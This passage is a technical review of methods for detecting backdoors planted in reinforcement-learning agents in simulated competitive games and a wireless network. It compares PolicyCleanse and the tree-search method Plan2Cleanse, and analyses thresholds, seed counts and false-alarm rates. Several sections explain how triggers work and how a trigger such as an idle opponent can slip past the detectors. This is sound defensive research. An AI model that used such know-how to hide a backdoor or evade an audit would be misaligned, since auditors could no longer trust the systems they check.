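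If $N$ is too small, the opponent has to stop before it has done enough to set off the backdoor. This is more likely with ants than with humanoids, because brief triggers have little effect on ants. The default trigger lasts 25 steps, but Guo and colleagues found that a 40-step trigger worked best against ants. However, $N$ does not have to match the trigger's length. Their humanoid search used 10 steps and still found pseudo-triggers for 25-step triggers. When they varied the attacker's trigger from 10 to 50 steps without changing the search settings, the search succeeded more often against longer triggers.

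A large $N$ makes the search harder. An ant's performing phase of 40 steps contains 40 × 8 = 320 numbers, and a humanoid's phase of 10 steps contains 10 × 17 = 170. A humanoid's phase of 40 steps would contain 680. Training also has to assign credit for a success across more actions.

A long performing phase also gives the probing policy time for an ordinary attack. A humanoid opponent might run across and knock the suspect agent down. The agent would then be on the ground when the observing phase began, which could count as a success under the rule for humanoids. Players in Run to Goal and You Shall Not Pass start some distance apart, so a phase of 10 steps leaves little time for contact. This is an inference from the rules of the games, and an auditor can check it by watching a replay of each success.

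### How long to watch, and why the opponent stops

Guo and colleagues set the length of the observing phase to $M = 50$ steps after trying lengths from 20 to 60 on 50 humanoid agents with backdoors. They counted an agent as detected if the search succeeded on at least one of 60 seeds. Detection improved as the phase grew longer and was best at 50 steps. They report the same conclusion for ant agents.

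The observing phase must be long enough for the failure to show in the rewards, but a longer phase uses more simulation time, and PPO learns only from the performing phase. With 10 performing steps and 50 observing steps, the probing policy takes no actions for five sixths of a humanoid episode.

The match may also end before the test does. A humanoid test takes 60 steps, but some of the games that Wang and colleagues sampled lasted only 40, so the auditor has to decide how to count the missing steps. As an invented example, suppose an agent loses 5 points a step. If it takes all 50 steps, $R_{\text{sum}}$ is 250, but if it loses the match after 30 steps, the total is 150. The faster failure would look milder unless the auditor included the 1,000-point penalty for losing or filled in the missing steps. This problem affects any test based on a sum of rewards.

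If the opponent kept attacking during the observing phase, the probing policy could earn the bonus by learning to play well, and the method would become ordinary opponent training. But a passive opponent also has drawbacks, even when its idleness is not the trigger.

A passive opponent can still physically block the suspect agent. In Run to Goal with ants, the probing policy might learn to walk into the suspect agent's path during the 40 performing steps and stop there. The suspect agent would then make less progress and earn less reward, whether or not it had a backdoor. An auditor could test for this by repeating the observing phase with the opponent's body moved out of the way. If the suspect agent's reward recovers, the obstruction probably caused the drop. Both the problem and the check are inferences from the rules of the game, and Guo and colleagues report no such test.

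### One seed within a run, many seeds across runs

Each run of the search uses a single environment seed for all its episodes. The starting positions can determine whether a movement triggers the backdoor, so if the seed changed every episode, the same actions might earn +1,000 in one episode and −1,000 in the next. PPO would then have trouble telling good actions from lucky starting positions.

The disadvantage is that the probing policy may learn a movement that works only from one starting position. Bansal and colleagues saw this kind of overfitting in a penalty shoot-out game, where a kicker trained with fixed starting positions learned to kick only from that ball position. The kicker did not learn to kick at all if the positions varied a lot from the beginning. They solved this by increasing the variation gradually. An auditor who only wants to know whether a pseudo-trigger exists can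 accept an overfitted one, because a single sequence that reliably causes a collapse is already informative.

The search can also fail because of an unlucky seed, so Guo and colleagues train a separate probing policy on each of many seeds. To see how many they needed, they drew random sets of seeds 1,000 times for each of 50 backdoored agents. In three of the four games, the search detected about 80% of the agents with one seed and all of them with three. This is roughly what one would expect if each seed had an independent 80% chance of detecting an agent, since all three would then fail only 0.8% of the time.

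Three seeds will not be enough for every agent. The lowest success rate the paper gives for ants is 11.6% of seeds within 2,000 iterations. At that rate, an auditor using three independent seeds would find a pseudo-trigger only 31% of the time, and would need 38 seeds for a 99% chance. These last two figures are this report's own calculations, and they are optimistic if some agents are hard to trigger from nearly every starting position.

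### What the search costs

Guo and colleagues timed the search on a computer with one NVIDIA 2080 Ti, a graphics card from 2018. A search of 2,500 iterations took about 357 minutes for an ant and 381 for a humanoid. The search usually found its first pseudo-trigger within 1,000 iterations, which took about 138 minutes for ants and 154 for humanoids. The researchers consider these times acceptable compared with the computation needed to train a competitive agent from scratch.

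The paper does not state whether these times are for one seed or for several run in parallel. If they are for one, testing three seeds in sequence would take 18 to 19 hours, and testing 38 would take more than nine days. The runs are independent, so an auditor with several computers can divide the seeds among them.

Chen and colleagues counted simulated steps, which do not depend on the hardware. In their rerun, the probing policy needed an average of 765 steps per trigger found with humanoids and 1,296 with ants. At the original phase lengths, an episode takes 60 steps for a humanoid and 90 for an ant, so the averages equal about 13 or 14 episodes. Yet on about 40% of the seeds, 1,000 episodes produced no trigger. The averages probably include many triggers from runs that had already found one, since a policy that has learned a working movement can repeat it with small variations. They are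 therefore a poor guide to how long an auditor will wait for a first trigger.

A benign agent takes the longest to test. The search should never find a convincing pseudo-trigger, so every seed runs to the auditor's limit, whereas the search on a backdoored agent can stop at the first one it finds.

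## From a drop in reward to a verdict on the agent

At the end of the search, the auditor has a long list of reward totals. The auditor then needs one rule for how low a total must be to count as a pseudo-trigger, and another for how many environment seeds must yield a pseudo-trigger before the agent counts as backdoored.

### The threshold for ants

Guo and colleagues compare each total with totals from reference games in which nobody provokes the agent. The ant plays 500 games against a passive opponent, and for each game the auditor computes $R_{\text{sum}}$, the sum of the ant's rewards over the observing phase with its sign flipped. A total of −20 means that the ant earned 20 points, and a positive total means that it lost points.

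The auditor then takes the median $m$ of the 500 totals and their median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance between a total and $m$:

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \mathrm{median}_i\, |R_i - m| .$$

The anomaly index of a new total $R$ is its distance above the median in units of scaled MAD:

$$\text{index}(R) = \frac{R - m}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}} .$$

A total with an index of 4 or more counts as abnormal, which puts the threshold at

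$$\tau = m + 4 \times 1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD} .$$

The factor 1.4826 converts the MAD into an estimate of the standard deviation. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, and 1 / 0.6745 = 1.4826. If the totals are normally distributed, an index of 4 therefore means that a total is four standard deviations above the median.

In an invented case with seven reference games instead of 500, the totals are −30, −26, −25, −20, −17, −15 and −12, so the median is −20. The distances from −20 are 10, 6, 5, 0, 3, 5 and 8, and their median is 5. The threshold is −20 + 4 × 1.4826 × 5 = 9.65. If the ant loses 30 points after a certain movement by the probing policy, the total is 30 and the index is 50 / 7.413, or about 6.7. The total is above the threshold, so the auditor records a pseudo-trigger.

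Using medians keeps one unusual game from distorting the threshold. Suppose the ant got stuck on its back in the last reference game and the total was 200 instead of −12. The median would still be −20 and the MAD would still be 5, so the threshold would not change. A threshold of four standard deviations above the mean would rise to more than 300, and the auditor would miss the collapse of 30 points.

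The reference games have to differ from each other. If the ant and the simulator are both deterministic and every reference game starts from the same seed, all 500 totals are equal, the MAD is zero and the index is undefined. Varying the seed solves this, but each search still runs from one fixed seed. If that seed starts the ant in an awkward position, its total may be high before anyone provokes it, and a slight nuisance could then push it over the threshold. The auditor can check for this by playing one more passive game from the search's seed and comparing the two totals. Both the problem with the fixed seed and the check are inferences from how the rule works.

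### Thousands of chances to cross the threshold

Over a long search, a benign ant could cross the threshold of four standard deviations by chance. If its totals were normally distributed, this would happen in about one game in 31,600. A search of 2,500 iterations plays at least 2,500 games from each seed. If those games were independent and varied as much as the reference games, about 7.6% of seeds would produce at least one chance crossing, and 99% of benign ants would cross at least once across 60 seeds.

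These figures are calculated from the rule. The real results were much better, with Guo and colleagues finding no pseudo-trigger on any benign ant. Totals from a fixed seed probably vary less than totals from many seeds, which would make chance crossings rarer. The calculation also ignores that the probing policy is trained to raise the total, which would make crossings more common.

The auditor can guard against chance collapses by replaying every candidate sequence and accepting it only if the collapse recurs, as Chen and colleagues do in their search. They use the same 4-MAD rule for ants. As a control, they ran backdoored agents without any trigger on 500 seeds, and none of these runs met the criteria, so the agents' ordinary play did not look like a failure.

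### The rule for humanoids

Guo and colleagues use a fall as the criterion for humanoids because they reason that a backdoored humanoid can lose only by falling. Chen and colleagues use the same criterion and define a fall as a sudden drop in the height of the body's centre of mass.

The rule is simple and needs no reference games, but without them it can't account for how often the agent falls anyway. A benign humanoid that falls in 2% of its games against a passive opponent would fall about 50 times in 2,500 games without any provocation. An auditor should therefore measure the suspect agent's normal rate of falling over the same number of steps, and require a candidate sequence to raise it sharply.

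A humanoid can also lose a race without falling, by walking slowly or in the wrong direction. An agent whose backdoor made it lose this way would not meet the criterion. For such an agent, the auditor could apply the threshold used for ants to the humanoid's reward, which includes points for forward speed. Neither paper reports comparing the two rules on the same agents.

### From one seed to the whole agent

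The trigger detection success rate (TDSR) is the share of environment seeds on which the search finds at least one pseudo-trigger. In PolicyCleanse, a single successful seed is enough to condemn the agent. If the search succeeds on each seed with probability $p$, and the seeds are independent, the probability of detecting the agent with $K$ seeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K .$$

The same formula applies to benign agents, with $p$ replaced by the probability that a search on one seed produces a false alarm. Searching more seeds therefore catches more backdoored agents but also wrongly flags more benign ones. The table uses the lowest TDSRs that Guo and colleagues report for ants (11.6%) and humanoids (36.6%), along with two invented false-alarm rates.

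| Seeds searched | Detection, TDSR 11.6% | Detection, TDSR 36.6% | False alarm, 0.1% per seed | False alarm, 1% per seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6% | 36.6% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 30.9% | 74.5% | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 70.9% | 99.0% | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 60 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 5.8% | 45.3% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |

Testing with sixty seeds would catch almost every ant with the lowest TDSR, but even a 1% false alarm rate per seed would flag nearly half of all benign agents as backdoored.

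The formula is correct for one agent with a known $p$ if the auditor draws the seeds at random. It can fail when $p$ is an average over many agents. Suppose half of a group of backdoored agents have a TDSR of 95% and the other half have a TDSR of 5%. The average is 50%, so the formula predicts that three seeds will detect 87.5% of the group. The true figure is 57%, because three seeds detect nearly all of the first half but only 14% of the second.

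Differences between agents can also make the formula overstate false alarms. If one benign agent in a hundred has a weakness that the search finds from every seed, and the other 99 have none, the average false alarm rate per seed is 1%. The rate per agent is also 1%, no matter how many seeds the auditor tries.

### A stricter rule in the first version

*Backdoor Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2022), an earlier version of the PolicyCleanse paper, classified an agent as backdoored only if the share of successful seeds exceeded a threshold, for which it suggested 10%. The version published in 2023 at ICCV, a computer vision conference, required only one successful seed.

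The 10% rule almost never flags a benign agent because of scattered false alarms. With 60 seeds, the rule requires at least seven successes, and a benign agent with a false alarm rate of 1% per seed would reach seven less than once in 100,000 tests. But a backdoored ant with a TDSR of 11.6% would reach seven only 55% of the time.

An auditor can choose a number in between. Requiring three successful seeds out of 60 would detect that ant 97.6% of the time and wrongly flag the benign agent 2.2% of the time, compared with 45.3% under the one-seed rule. These figures assume independent seeds, and no published experiment has tested the three-seed rule. The rule also takes longer to apply because the auditor cannot stop at the first success.

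### The published results

Guo and colleagues evaluated PolicyCleanse on 50 backdoored and 50 benign agents in each of the four settings. Each backdoored agent had its own randomly chosen trigger. They tested fast-failing agents and the two variants that stand still or move at random after the trigger.

Within 2,000 iterations, the search found pseudo-triggers on at least 11.6% of seeds for ants and at least 36.6% for humanoids. The rates were lower for the two variants than for the fast-failing agents, and Guo and colleagues attribute this to the variants' milder failures. The search found no pseudo-triggers on benign agents. With several seeds per agent and up to 2,500 iterations, the method classified every agent correctly.

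Repeating the search from new seeds helps detect this kind of backdoor. Accuracy was about 80% in three of the four settings with one seed, and rose to 100% in all four with three seeds. The agents missed with one seed must have been detectable from others, because accuracy would have stayed at about 80% if the search had failed on them from every seed.

Running more seeds cannot make up for a test that cannot register the failure. When Guo and colleagues varied the length of the observing phase, they allowed 60 seeds per agent but still detected fewer agents with shorter phases. By the formula, an agent with a TDSR of about 1.1% has an even chance of escaping detection over 60 seeds. The shorter phase had probably reduced the TDSR of the agents that escaped to around that level or lower.

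### Why the success rates do not fit together

If the auditor draws one seed at random for each agent, the expected accuracy equals the agents' average TDSR. An accuracy of 80% with one seed therefore implies an average TDSR of about 80%, far above the reported minimums of 11.6% and 36.6%. A minimum can be much lower than an average, but the result for three seeds suggests that few agents are near the minimum. A single ant with a TDSR of 11.6% would go undetected with three randomly drawn seeds 69% of the time, which would lower the average accuracy for 50 agents from 100% to 98.6%. A chart could show that as 100%. If ten of the 50 ants had a TDSR this low, accuracy could not exceed about 86%.

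In the earlier version of the paper, Guo and colleagues reported a success rate of at least 46.7% within 2,000 iterations and a median above 60%. That version did not include the two variants with milder failures. Adding them would explain why the minimum fell to 11.6% in the later version. The experiment on the number of seeds has the same results in both versions, so it may have used only fast-failing agents.

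This explains only part of the gap. If the median TDSR of a group of agents is 60%, the average can be at most 80%, which requires half of the agents to be at 60% and the other half at 100%. Testing with three seeds would then detect 96.8% of the group, since 6.4% of the weaker half would still be missed. A median well above 60% would fit better, as would a longer search in the experiment on seeds. Chen and colleagues attribute the 80% figure to a budget of 3,000 episodes, and their rerun with 1,000 episodes succeeded on about 60% of seeds.

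The ICCV version gives the minimums of 11.6% and 36.6% in its main results and the 80% and 100% figures in its later experiment, but does not reconcile them. An auditor would be safer planning for the lowest reported rate, which means about 60 seeds for an ant, and confirming each success by replay so that the extra seeds do not lead to more false alarms.

### How much the perfect score proves

Raising no false alarms on 50 benign agents is a good result, but the sample is small. If the true false alarm rate were 5.8%, a test of 50 agents would still produce no false alarms 5% of the time, so the 95% upper bound on the rate in each setting is about 6%. By the same reasoning, detecting 50 out of 50 backdoored agents is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 94%.

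Pooling the 200 benign agents from all four settings lowers the upper bound to about 1.5%. But pooling only makes sense if the settings have similar false alarm rates, and ants and humanoids use different decision rules. Counting every search as a separate trial would lower the bound much further, but it would be misleading, because a benign agent with an exploitable weakness would probably set off alarms on many seeds. An auditor therefore learns much less from 500 searches on one agent than from one search on each of 500 agents.

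The bounds also assume that the tested agents resemble those the auditor will meet, which depends more on the experiment's design than on its size. In every setting except Sumo, the benign agents were feed-forward networks and the backdoored agents were LSTMs, so a detector that only distinguished the two architectures would have scored perfectly.

The agent's architecture could plausibly affect the test. Once the probing policy stops moving, only current observations can affect a feed-forward agent, such as its own awkward posture or an opponent in its path. An LSTM also has an internal state that depends on the opponent's earlier movements. If those movements were unlike anything in its training, the LSTM might play badly for a while even without a backdoor. The benign agents in these three settings could not fail in this way, so their clean record is weak evidence about benign agents with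 memory.

The benign and backdoored agents probably also differed in how they were trained. BackdooRL agents learn by imitating recordings, whereas Guo and colleagues built their benign agents following Bansal and colleagues, whose agents learned by playing against each other. A network that has only imitated recorded games may cope worse with situations the recordings don't cover, which would make backdoored agents easier to disrupt for reasons unrelated to the trigger.

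The comparison is fairer in Sumo, where both groups of agents were recurrent. But almost any unusual movement set off the Sumo backdoors, so finding them is weak evidence that the search can find a backdoor that fewer movements trigger.

A better control group would be LSTMs trained by behavioural cloning on the same recordings, with the poisoned games left out. These agents would differ from the backdoored ones only in lacking the backdoor. If the search found no pseudo-triggers on them either, memory and imitation could no longer explain the results. The experiment would require no new methods, because the attacker's training procedure produces such agents when the poisoning rate is zero.

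The length of the observing phase may also suit the tested agents unusually well. Guo and colleagues chose it using 50 backdoored agents, and if these were the same 50 as in the main results, the reported accuracy is slightly too high.

### When the reference games already contain the failure

The threshold for ants depends on a passive opponent leaving the backdoor inactive. If the trigger is an opponent standing still, as in the main experiments of Wang and colleagues, the ant would see it in every reference game, and the auditor would mistake the resulting failure for normal play. This risk is an inference from the two methods, and no published test has measured it.

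The effect could be severe. If the reference games are as long as the search's episodes, a passive opponent in an ant test stands still for 90 steps. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, an idle trigger of 100 steps cut the ant's win rate from 49.9% to 5.0%, so nearly all of the reference games could contain the failure. Suppose they do, and the reference totals now have a median of 30 and a MAD of 8. The threshold then rises from 9.65 to 77.4, and the index of a 30-point collapse falls from 6.7 in the earlier example to zero.

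Even partial contamination can make the auditor miss a collapse. The threshold is the median plus almost six times the MAD, and although the median withstands outliers until they make up half of the data, the MAD grows much earlier. Suppose ordinary totals are normally distributed with a median of −20 and a MAD of 5. If collapses of 30 points replace a quarter of them, the threshold rises to about 30, so a collapse of that size barely counts. With 40% contamination, the threshold is about 73 and the auditor misses the collapse.

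The published results do not cover backdoors triggered by an opponent that never moves, because Guo and colleagues gave their agents random triggers. An auditor can check for one by examining the reference totals before using them. A competent ant should earn points in a race against such an opponent. If it mostly loses points, or if its totals form two separate clusters, the passive opponent may be triggering a backdoor.

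A second set of reference games, played against an opponent that moves, also helps. Chen and colleagues calculate their threshold from 500 random action sequences instead of passive games. Random movement can also trigger a backdoor. In their experiments with ants, it did so at least once on 58.6% of seeds, with up to 1,000 attempts per seed. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 0.09%, and 500 reference games would contain fewer than one failure on average, which would hardly change the median and MAD.

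When the threshold comes from random movement, the idle trigger is easy to detect. The opponent stays still during the observing phase, which sets off the failure and pushes the total above the uncontaminated threshold. The search therefore succeeds on most seeds, whatever the probing policy did beforehand. The same happens with humanoids, because the rule about falling uses no reference games. In both cases the auditor would reach the right verdict but might record the wrong movement as the pseudo-trigger.

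## Searching for the trigger with a planning tree

PolicyCleanse trains a neural network for every environment seed, although the auditor only needs the sequence of moves that the network makes. Plan2Cleanse, which Chen and colleagues published in May 2026, searches for that sequence directly, without training a network. It tries opponent moves in a simulator, records how badly the suspect agent does after each one, and extends the sequences that harm the agent most. The same record can later help repair the agent during play.

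### How tree search works

The method adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a way of planning by simulation that is best known from computer Go. Each node of the tree is a state of the game, and each branch is an action the opponent could take in that state. The frozen suspect agent again counts as part of the environment. Starting from a single node, the root, the search repeats four steps:

1. **Selection:** follow branches from the root to a node worth extending.
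2. **Expansion:** try a new action there and add the resulting state to the tree.
3. **Rollout:** play on for a fixed number of steps, without adding nodes, to see how the position turns out.
4. **Backup:** use the result to update the value of every action on the path back to the root.

With ten possible actions at each of ten steps, there are ten billion sequences. If the suspect agent still plays well after a given first action, the search can skip most of the billion sequences that begin with that action.

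Safety engineers had already used tree search to find failures. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used it in *Adaptive Stress Testing* to look for the most likely events that would lead a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system into a near miss.

### Choosing among infinitely many actions

A robot's joint can push with any force within a range, so each node has infinitely many branches. As *Continuous Monte Carlo Graph Search* (2022) explains, this makes ordinary tree search infeasible. A common remedy, progressive widening, adds new actions slowly as the search revisits a node. It determines when to try a new action, but not which one.

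Chen and colleagues take their answer from *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Continuous Spaces Using Voronoi Optimistic Optimization* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2020). Each action already tried at a node has a Voronoi cell, the set of actions closer to it than to any other tried action. The search draws its next action at random from the whole range with probability $\omega$, and otherwise from the cell of the best action so far. Each new action divides a cell, so the search gradually narrows in on the promising region.

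The computer can draw random actions until one lands closer to the best action than to any other, so it never has to work out the cells' boundaries, which would be hard with 17 joints. Kim and colleagues found it more efficient to draw the actions from a bell curve centred on the best action. They tested the rule on standard mathematical functions with up to 20 dimensions, slightly more than a humanoid's action has. Its advantage over other methods was clearest in the higher dimensions.

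### Scoring and accepting a sequence

The score of a sequence of $T$ opponent actions is the suspect agent's discounted reward with its sign reversed:

$$Q(a_{1:T}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\,(-r_t).$$

If the suspect agent's play is partly random, $Q$ is the average of this sum. The length $T$ is 60 steps for ants and 10 for humanoids. Unlike PolicyCleanse's all-or-nothing final reward, this score rises with every point the suspect agent loses, so the tree search can learn from small losses.

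When the search tries an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, it updates the action's value to

$$\hat{Q}(s_t, a_t) = -r_t + \gamma \max_{a_{t+1}} \hat{Q}(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}).$$

The value of an action is the value of the best continuation found so far. An average would hide a rare trigger, because one harmful continuation among a hundred harmless ones would barely change the average.

Taking the maximum is safe only if the same actions always lead to the same result, which is the justification Kim and colleagues give for it. *Voronoi Progressive Widening* (2020) also describes Kim and colleagues' tree method as covering only deterministic problems. When results vary by chance, taking the maximum favours lucky ones. If 1,000 equally harmless sequences have random scores that follow a bell curve, the top-scoring sequence will look about 3.2 standard deviations more harmful to the suspect agent than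 the average one.

Chen and colleagues replay each candidate trigger and accept it only if it reliably causes the failure. A humanoid has to fall, and an ant's reward has to drop past the outlier threshold. If chance affects the results, the replay should use fresh random numbers, because reusing the original ones would reproduce a lucky result.

The published algorithm doesn't specify how the search picks a node to extend or how the opponent moves during a rollout, so an auditor must choose both. It also has no observing phase in which the opponent must stay passive. The opponent ant could therefore raise its score by shoving or blocking the suspect agent for up to 60 steps. To check for this, an auditor can replay the sequence, stop the opponent at the end and see whether the suspect agent recovers. This check is inferred from the two methods' designs, and Chen and colleagues do not report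 running it.

### A small worked search

In an invented game, the opponent's action is a single number from −1 (lean fully left) to 1 (lean fully right). Each sequence lasts three steps, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The opponent stands upright during rollouts. The suspect agent earns +1 per step when it plays well.

| Expansion | Opponent's actions before the rollout | How the search chose the newest action | Suspect agent's rewards | Score |
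|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | At random, since nothing had been tried | +1, +1, +1 | −2.71 |
| 2 | 0.4 | At random, with probability $\omega$ | +1, 0, −1 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 0.8 | From the best cell, −0.05 to 1 | +1, −5, −5 | 7.55 |
| 4 | 0.8, then −0.2 | At random, at a new node | +1, −5, −10 | 11.6 |

The second action, 0.4, makes the suspect agent stumble, so 0.4 becomes the best action so far. Its cell starts at −0.05, halfway between −0.5 and 0.4, and runs to the end of the range. The third action comes from this cell and does much more harm. The third action's cell runs from 0.6 to 1, a fifth of the full range.

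The fourth expansion adds a second move after the lean of 0.8. The score is −1 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 10 = 11.6, so the value of leaning 0.8 rises from 7.55 to 11.6. If the second move had let the suspect agent earn +1 at every step, the new score would have been −2.71 and the value would have stayed at 7.55. Averaging the two scores instead of keeping the higher one would have lowered the value to 2.42. The auditor would then replay the sequence 0.8, −0.2 from the start and apply the acceptance rule.

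The stumble at 0.4 guided the search toward the trigger. If only leans above 0.6 had any effect, the first two actions would have tied, and the search would have been little better than guessing until it landed in the right region by chance. One random draw in five would land there in this example, but if 17 joints each had to be in the right fifth of their range, only about one draw in 760 billion would. The method's advantage over random search therefore depends on near misses doing some harm, which is an inference from the algorithm.

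### Results on ants and humanoids

Chen and colleagues compared random actions, PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse in Run to Goal, giving each method 1,000 episodes on each of 500 seeds. They built 10 backdoored policies for each type of body. Some triggers were hand-designed movements, such as bending a limb, and others were random sequences of actions.

| | TDSR, ants | TDSR, humanoids | Steps per trigger, ants | Steps per trigger, humanoids |
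|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.586 | 0.030 | not reported | not reported |
| PolicyCleanse | 0.595 | 0.609 | 1,296 | 765 |
| Plan2Cleanse | 0.946 | 0.997 | 384 | 46 |

Plan2Cleanse was also more consistent. Its TDSR had a standard deviation of 0.032 for ants and 0.010 for humanoids, compared with 0.175 and 0.083 for PolicyCleanse. If every agent had the average TDSR and seeds were independent, an auditor would need two seeds with Plan2Cleanse, rather than six with PolicyCleanse, for a 99% chance of detecting a backdoored ant. For a humanoid, the auditor would need one seed rather than five.

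Giving both methods the same number of episodes does not explain the gap between their results. At its original settings, a PolicyCleanse episode lasts 60 steps for humanoids and 90 for ants, while the tree search's sequences last 10 and 60. PolicyCleanse therefore probably had more simulated play, unless replays made up the difference. But Chen and colleagues ran PolicyCleanse themselves, and it does better with more episodes.

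For a humanoid, 46 steps is fewer than five complete sequences. Like PolicyCleanse's averages, this figure probably includes many repeat successes, so it is a poor estimate of how long it takes to find a first trigger.

Kim and colleagues saw a similar contrast between tree search and PPO when planning a robot's movements. In a task of packing boxes into a storage room, their tree search found plans for up to 15 boxes within 1,000 simulations. The trained policies packed at most 8 with the same amount of simulated experience. In a second task, PPO learned to clear only one or two obstacles, in a way that blocked access to the rest. Kim and colleagues attribute these failures to rewards that were rare and came late, like PolicyCleanse's final reward.

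Training can beat tree search when the reward gives better guidance. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) searched for ways to make a simulated car hit a pedestrian at a crossing. Their trained policy found more probable collisions than tree search did, with fewer calls to the simulator. The penalty for an episode without a collision grew with the distance between the car and the pedestrian, so near misses scored better than wide ones.

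The tree search in that experiment was also at a disadvantage because it chose random-number seeds instead of actions. Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated movements, so it could not refine a promising choice as the Voronoi rule does. The trained policy could also observe the simulation's state, which the tree search ignored. Koren and colleagues' result suggests that PolicyCleanse might catch up somewhat if its final reward grew with the damage, though nobody has reported testing this on backdoored agents.

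### How hard are the ant triggers to find?

With six seeds, random actions would detect about 99.5% of backdoored ants if each had the average TDSR. A high detection rate on ants is therefore weak evidence that training a probing policy helps.

If every random episode had the same chance of success, random search would need roughly 3,300 episodes per seed to match Plan2Cleanse's TDSR on ants and roughly 190,000 on humanoids. The true figures are probably higher, because the chance varies between seeds and the easy seeds succeed first. The tree's guidance therefore seems to save a moderate amount of work on ants and far more on humanoids.

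The tree search also succeeded on many of the seeds where the other methods failed. Few seeds therefore seem to lack a pseudo-trigger, so when PolicyCleanse finds nothing on an ant's seed, its search has usually missed one.

Some of the random successes on ants may be unrelated to the backdoor. Random search draws the same kind of action sequences that were used to set the ant's threshold, so a few would cross it by chance. If the totals were normally distributed, about 3% of seeds would have at least one such crossing in 1,000 episodes. A rate of 58.6% would require only about one extreme total per 1,100 episodes, which is plausible if the distribution has a long tail.

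The results on benign agents count against this explanation. Chen and colleagues ran their full search on benign agents in every environment and found no valid triggers, even though the search is designed to produce extreme totals. But they do not report how many benign agents they tested or whether these agents had recurrent networks. Running random search on benign ants with the same threshold would settle the question more directly.

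### A backdoor in a wireless network

The third environment is a simulated mobile phone network. The suspect agent is a controller that assigns phones to base stations and divides up transmission power. The attacker controls one phone and activates the backdoor by sending a crafted sequence of signal measurements. A candidate sequence counts as a trigger if the attacker's phone disrupts another phone's connection after the signal had been stable.

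Chen and colleagues grouped the backdoored controllers by how readily they responded to the trigger.

| How often the trigger activates the backdoor | Random actions | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost every time | 0.013 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| With medium frequency | 0.020 | 0.484 | 0.906 |
| Rarely | 0.015 | 0.121 | 0.735 |

Random search failed almost completely in all three groups, so these triggers are hard to hit by chance even when the backdoor responds reliably. Both guided methods did well when it responded reliably, and the 0.013 difference between them is smaller than either method's standard deviation. As the backdoor became less responsive, PolicyCleanse's success rate fell much faster than the other guided method's.

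The gap may come from how the two methods use a success. PPO needs repeated successes, but if a trigger works one time in ten, the probing policy receives −1,000 points nine times for every +1,000. The tree search keeps the best result it has seen, so a single success is enough to direct further search toward it. Chen and colleagues reported the gap but did not test this explanation.

Unresponsive backdoors also make it harder to choose a pass threshold for the replay test. A trigger that works 20% of the time will succeed in all three of three independent replays only 0.8% of the time, so a rule that requires three successes would almost always reject it. A better test would replay the candidate many times and compare the agent's failure rate with its rate in ordinary play.

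Distance from the base station also affected detection. Among phones far from it, with maximum data rates below 0.5 gigabytes per second, Plan2Cleanse had a detection rate of 0.72 and PolicyCleanse had 0.40. The two methods performed similarly among phones close to the station, with maximum rates above 5 gigabytes per second. Chen and colleagues explain that a strong signal masks the trigger's effect. An auditor who can choose the starting conditions should include some that leave the agent little margin for error, because the trigger's damage will be easier to see.

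### When the reward is noisy or rare

Chen and colleagues also tested the search with less informative rewards in Run to Goal, using 30 seeds for each test. In one test, they added random noise to the reward at every step. The TDSR stayed largely stable, and they counted no false positives in 100,000 episodes, even when the noise was strong. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the false positive rate is therefore about 0.003% per episode, or about 3% per seed, because each search runs for 1,000 episodes.

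In the other test, the suspect agent received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the match. The TDSR stayed close to 1 for both bodies. This is surprising for humanoids, because the search covers only 10 steps and a fast-failing humanoid takes about 54 steps on average to lose this game. Most sequences should have ended before any reward arrived, with no rewards to compare.

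The rule about falling may have guided the search instead. Chen and colleagues write that an auditor can use such a rule as an alternative reward, but do not say whether they did so in this test. So the result does not prove that wins and losses alone can guide a search this deep.

Detection improved as the length $T$ increased to a moderate value, then levelled off, and it changed little across a wide range of $\omega$. Because the search was not very sensitive to these settings, the method is easier to use in a new game. However, it remains unclear how much of its success comes from the Voronoi rule and how much from the tree itself.

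### Choosing between a tree and a trained opponent

The tree search has to return to earlier states repeatedly to try different actions from them. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* calls this ability local simulator access and shows that it allows some learning guarantees that were previously unattainable. A physics simulator can usually save and restore a state, but a physical robot or a live phone network can't.

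If the simulator can only restart from the beginning, the auditor can replay all the actions that led to the desired state. Lee et al. and Koren et al. use this approach for simulators with hidden states. It works only if every random choice repeats exactly, including the suspect agent's own, so the auditor has to control the random-number generator. Replaying also takes longer than restoring a saved state. To extend an ant's sequence at step 30 of 60, the auditor simulates only the last 30 steps from a saved state, but all 60 when replaying from the start.

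If the agent is recurrent, the auditor has to save and restore its memory as well as the positions of the bodies. Guo and colleagues built their backdoored agents as LSTMs with two layers of 128 neurons, which store two numbers per neuron between steps, or 512 in total. If the auditor didn't restore these numbers, a trigger from one branch of the tree could remain in the agent's memory in the next and make it fail there after a harmless movement. The search would then attribute the failure to the wrong actions.

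This requirement is an inference from how LSTMs work. It matters most when the agent runs on a supplier's server, where the auditor may be able to send observations and receive actions but not reset the memory to an earlier step. Starting a new session and replaying the whole sequence avoids the problem. Even an auditor who can restore the memory should run the final replay from the start with cleared memory, to catch any errors in how the memory was saved and restored.

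PolicyCleanse needs only to play complete episodes from the same starting conditions, so it suits simulators that can restart a game but cannot save its state midway. Its probing policy also reacts to what it observes, whereas the tree search produces a fixed list of actions. The policy might therefore adjust to a small change in the starting position that could make the fixed list fail, although neither paper compares the two on this.

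The published comparison favours the tree search when the auditor has a simulator that can restore states, especially if the backdoor responds unreliably. Without a simulator, an auditor cannot use either search as published and may have to rely on methods such as Guo and Huang's, which flags suspicious steps during play.

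## Telling a planted backdoor from an ordinary weakness

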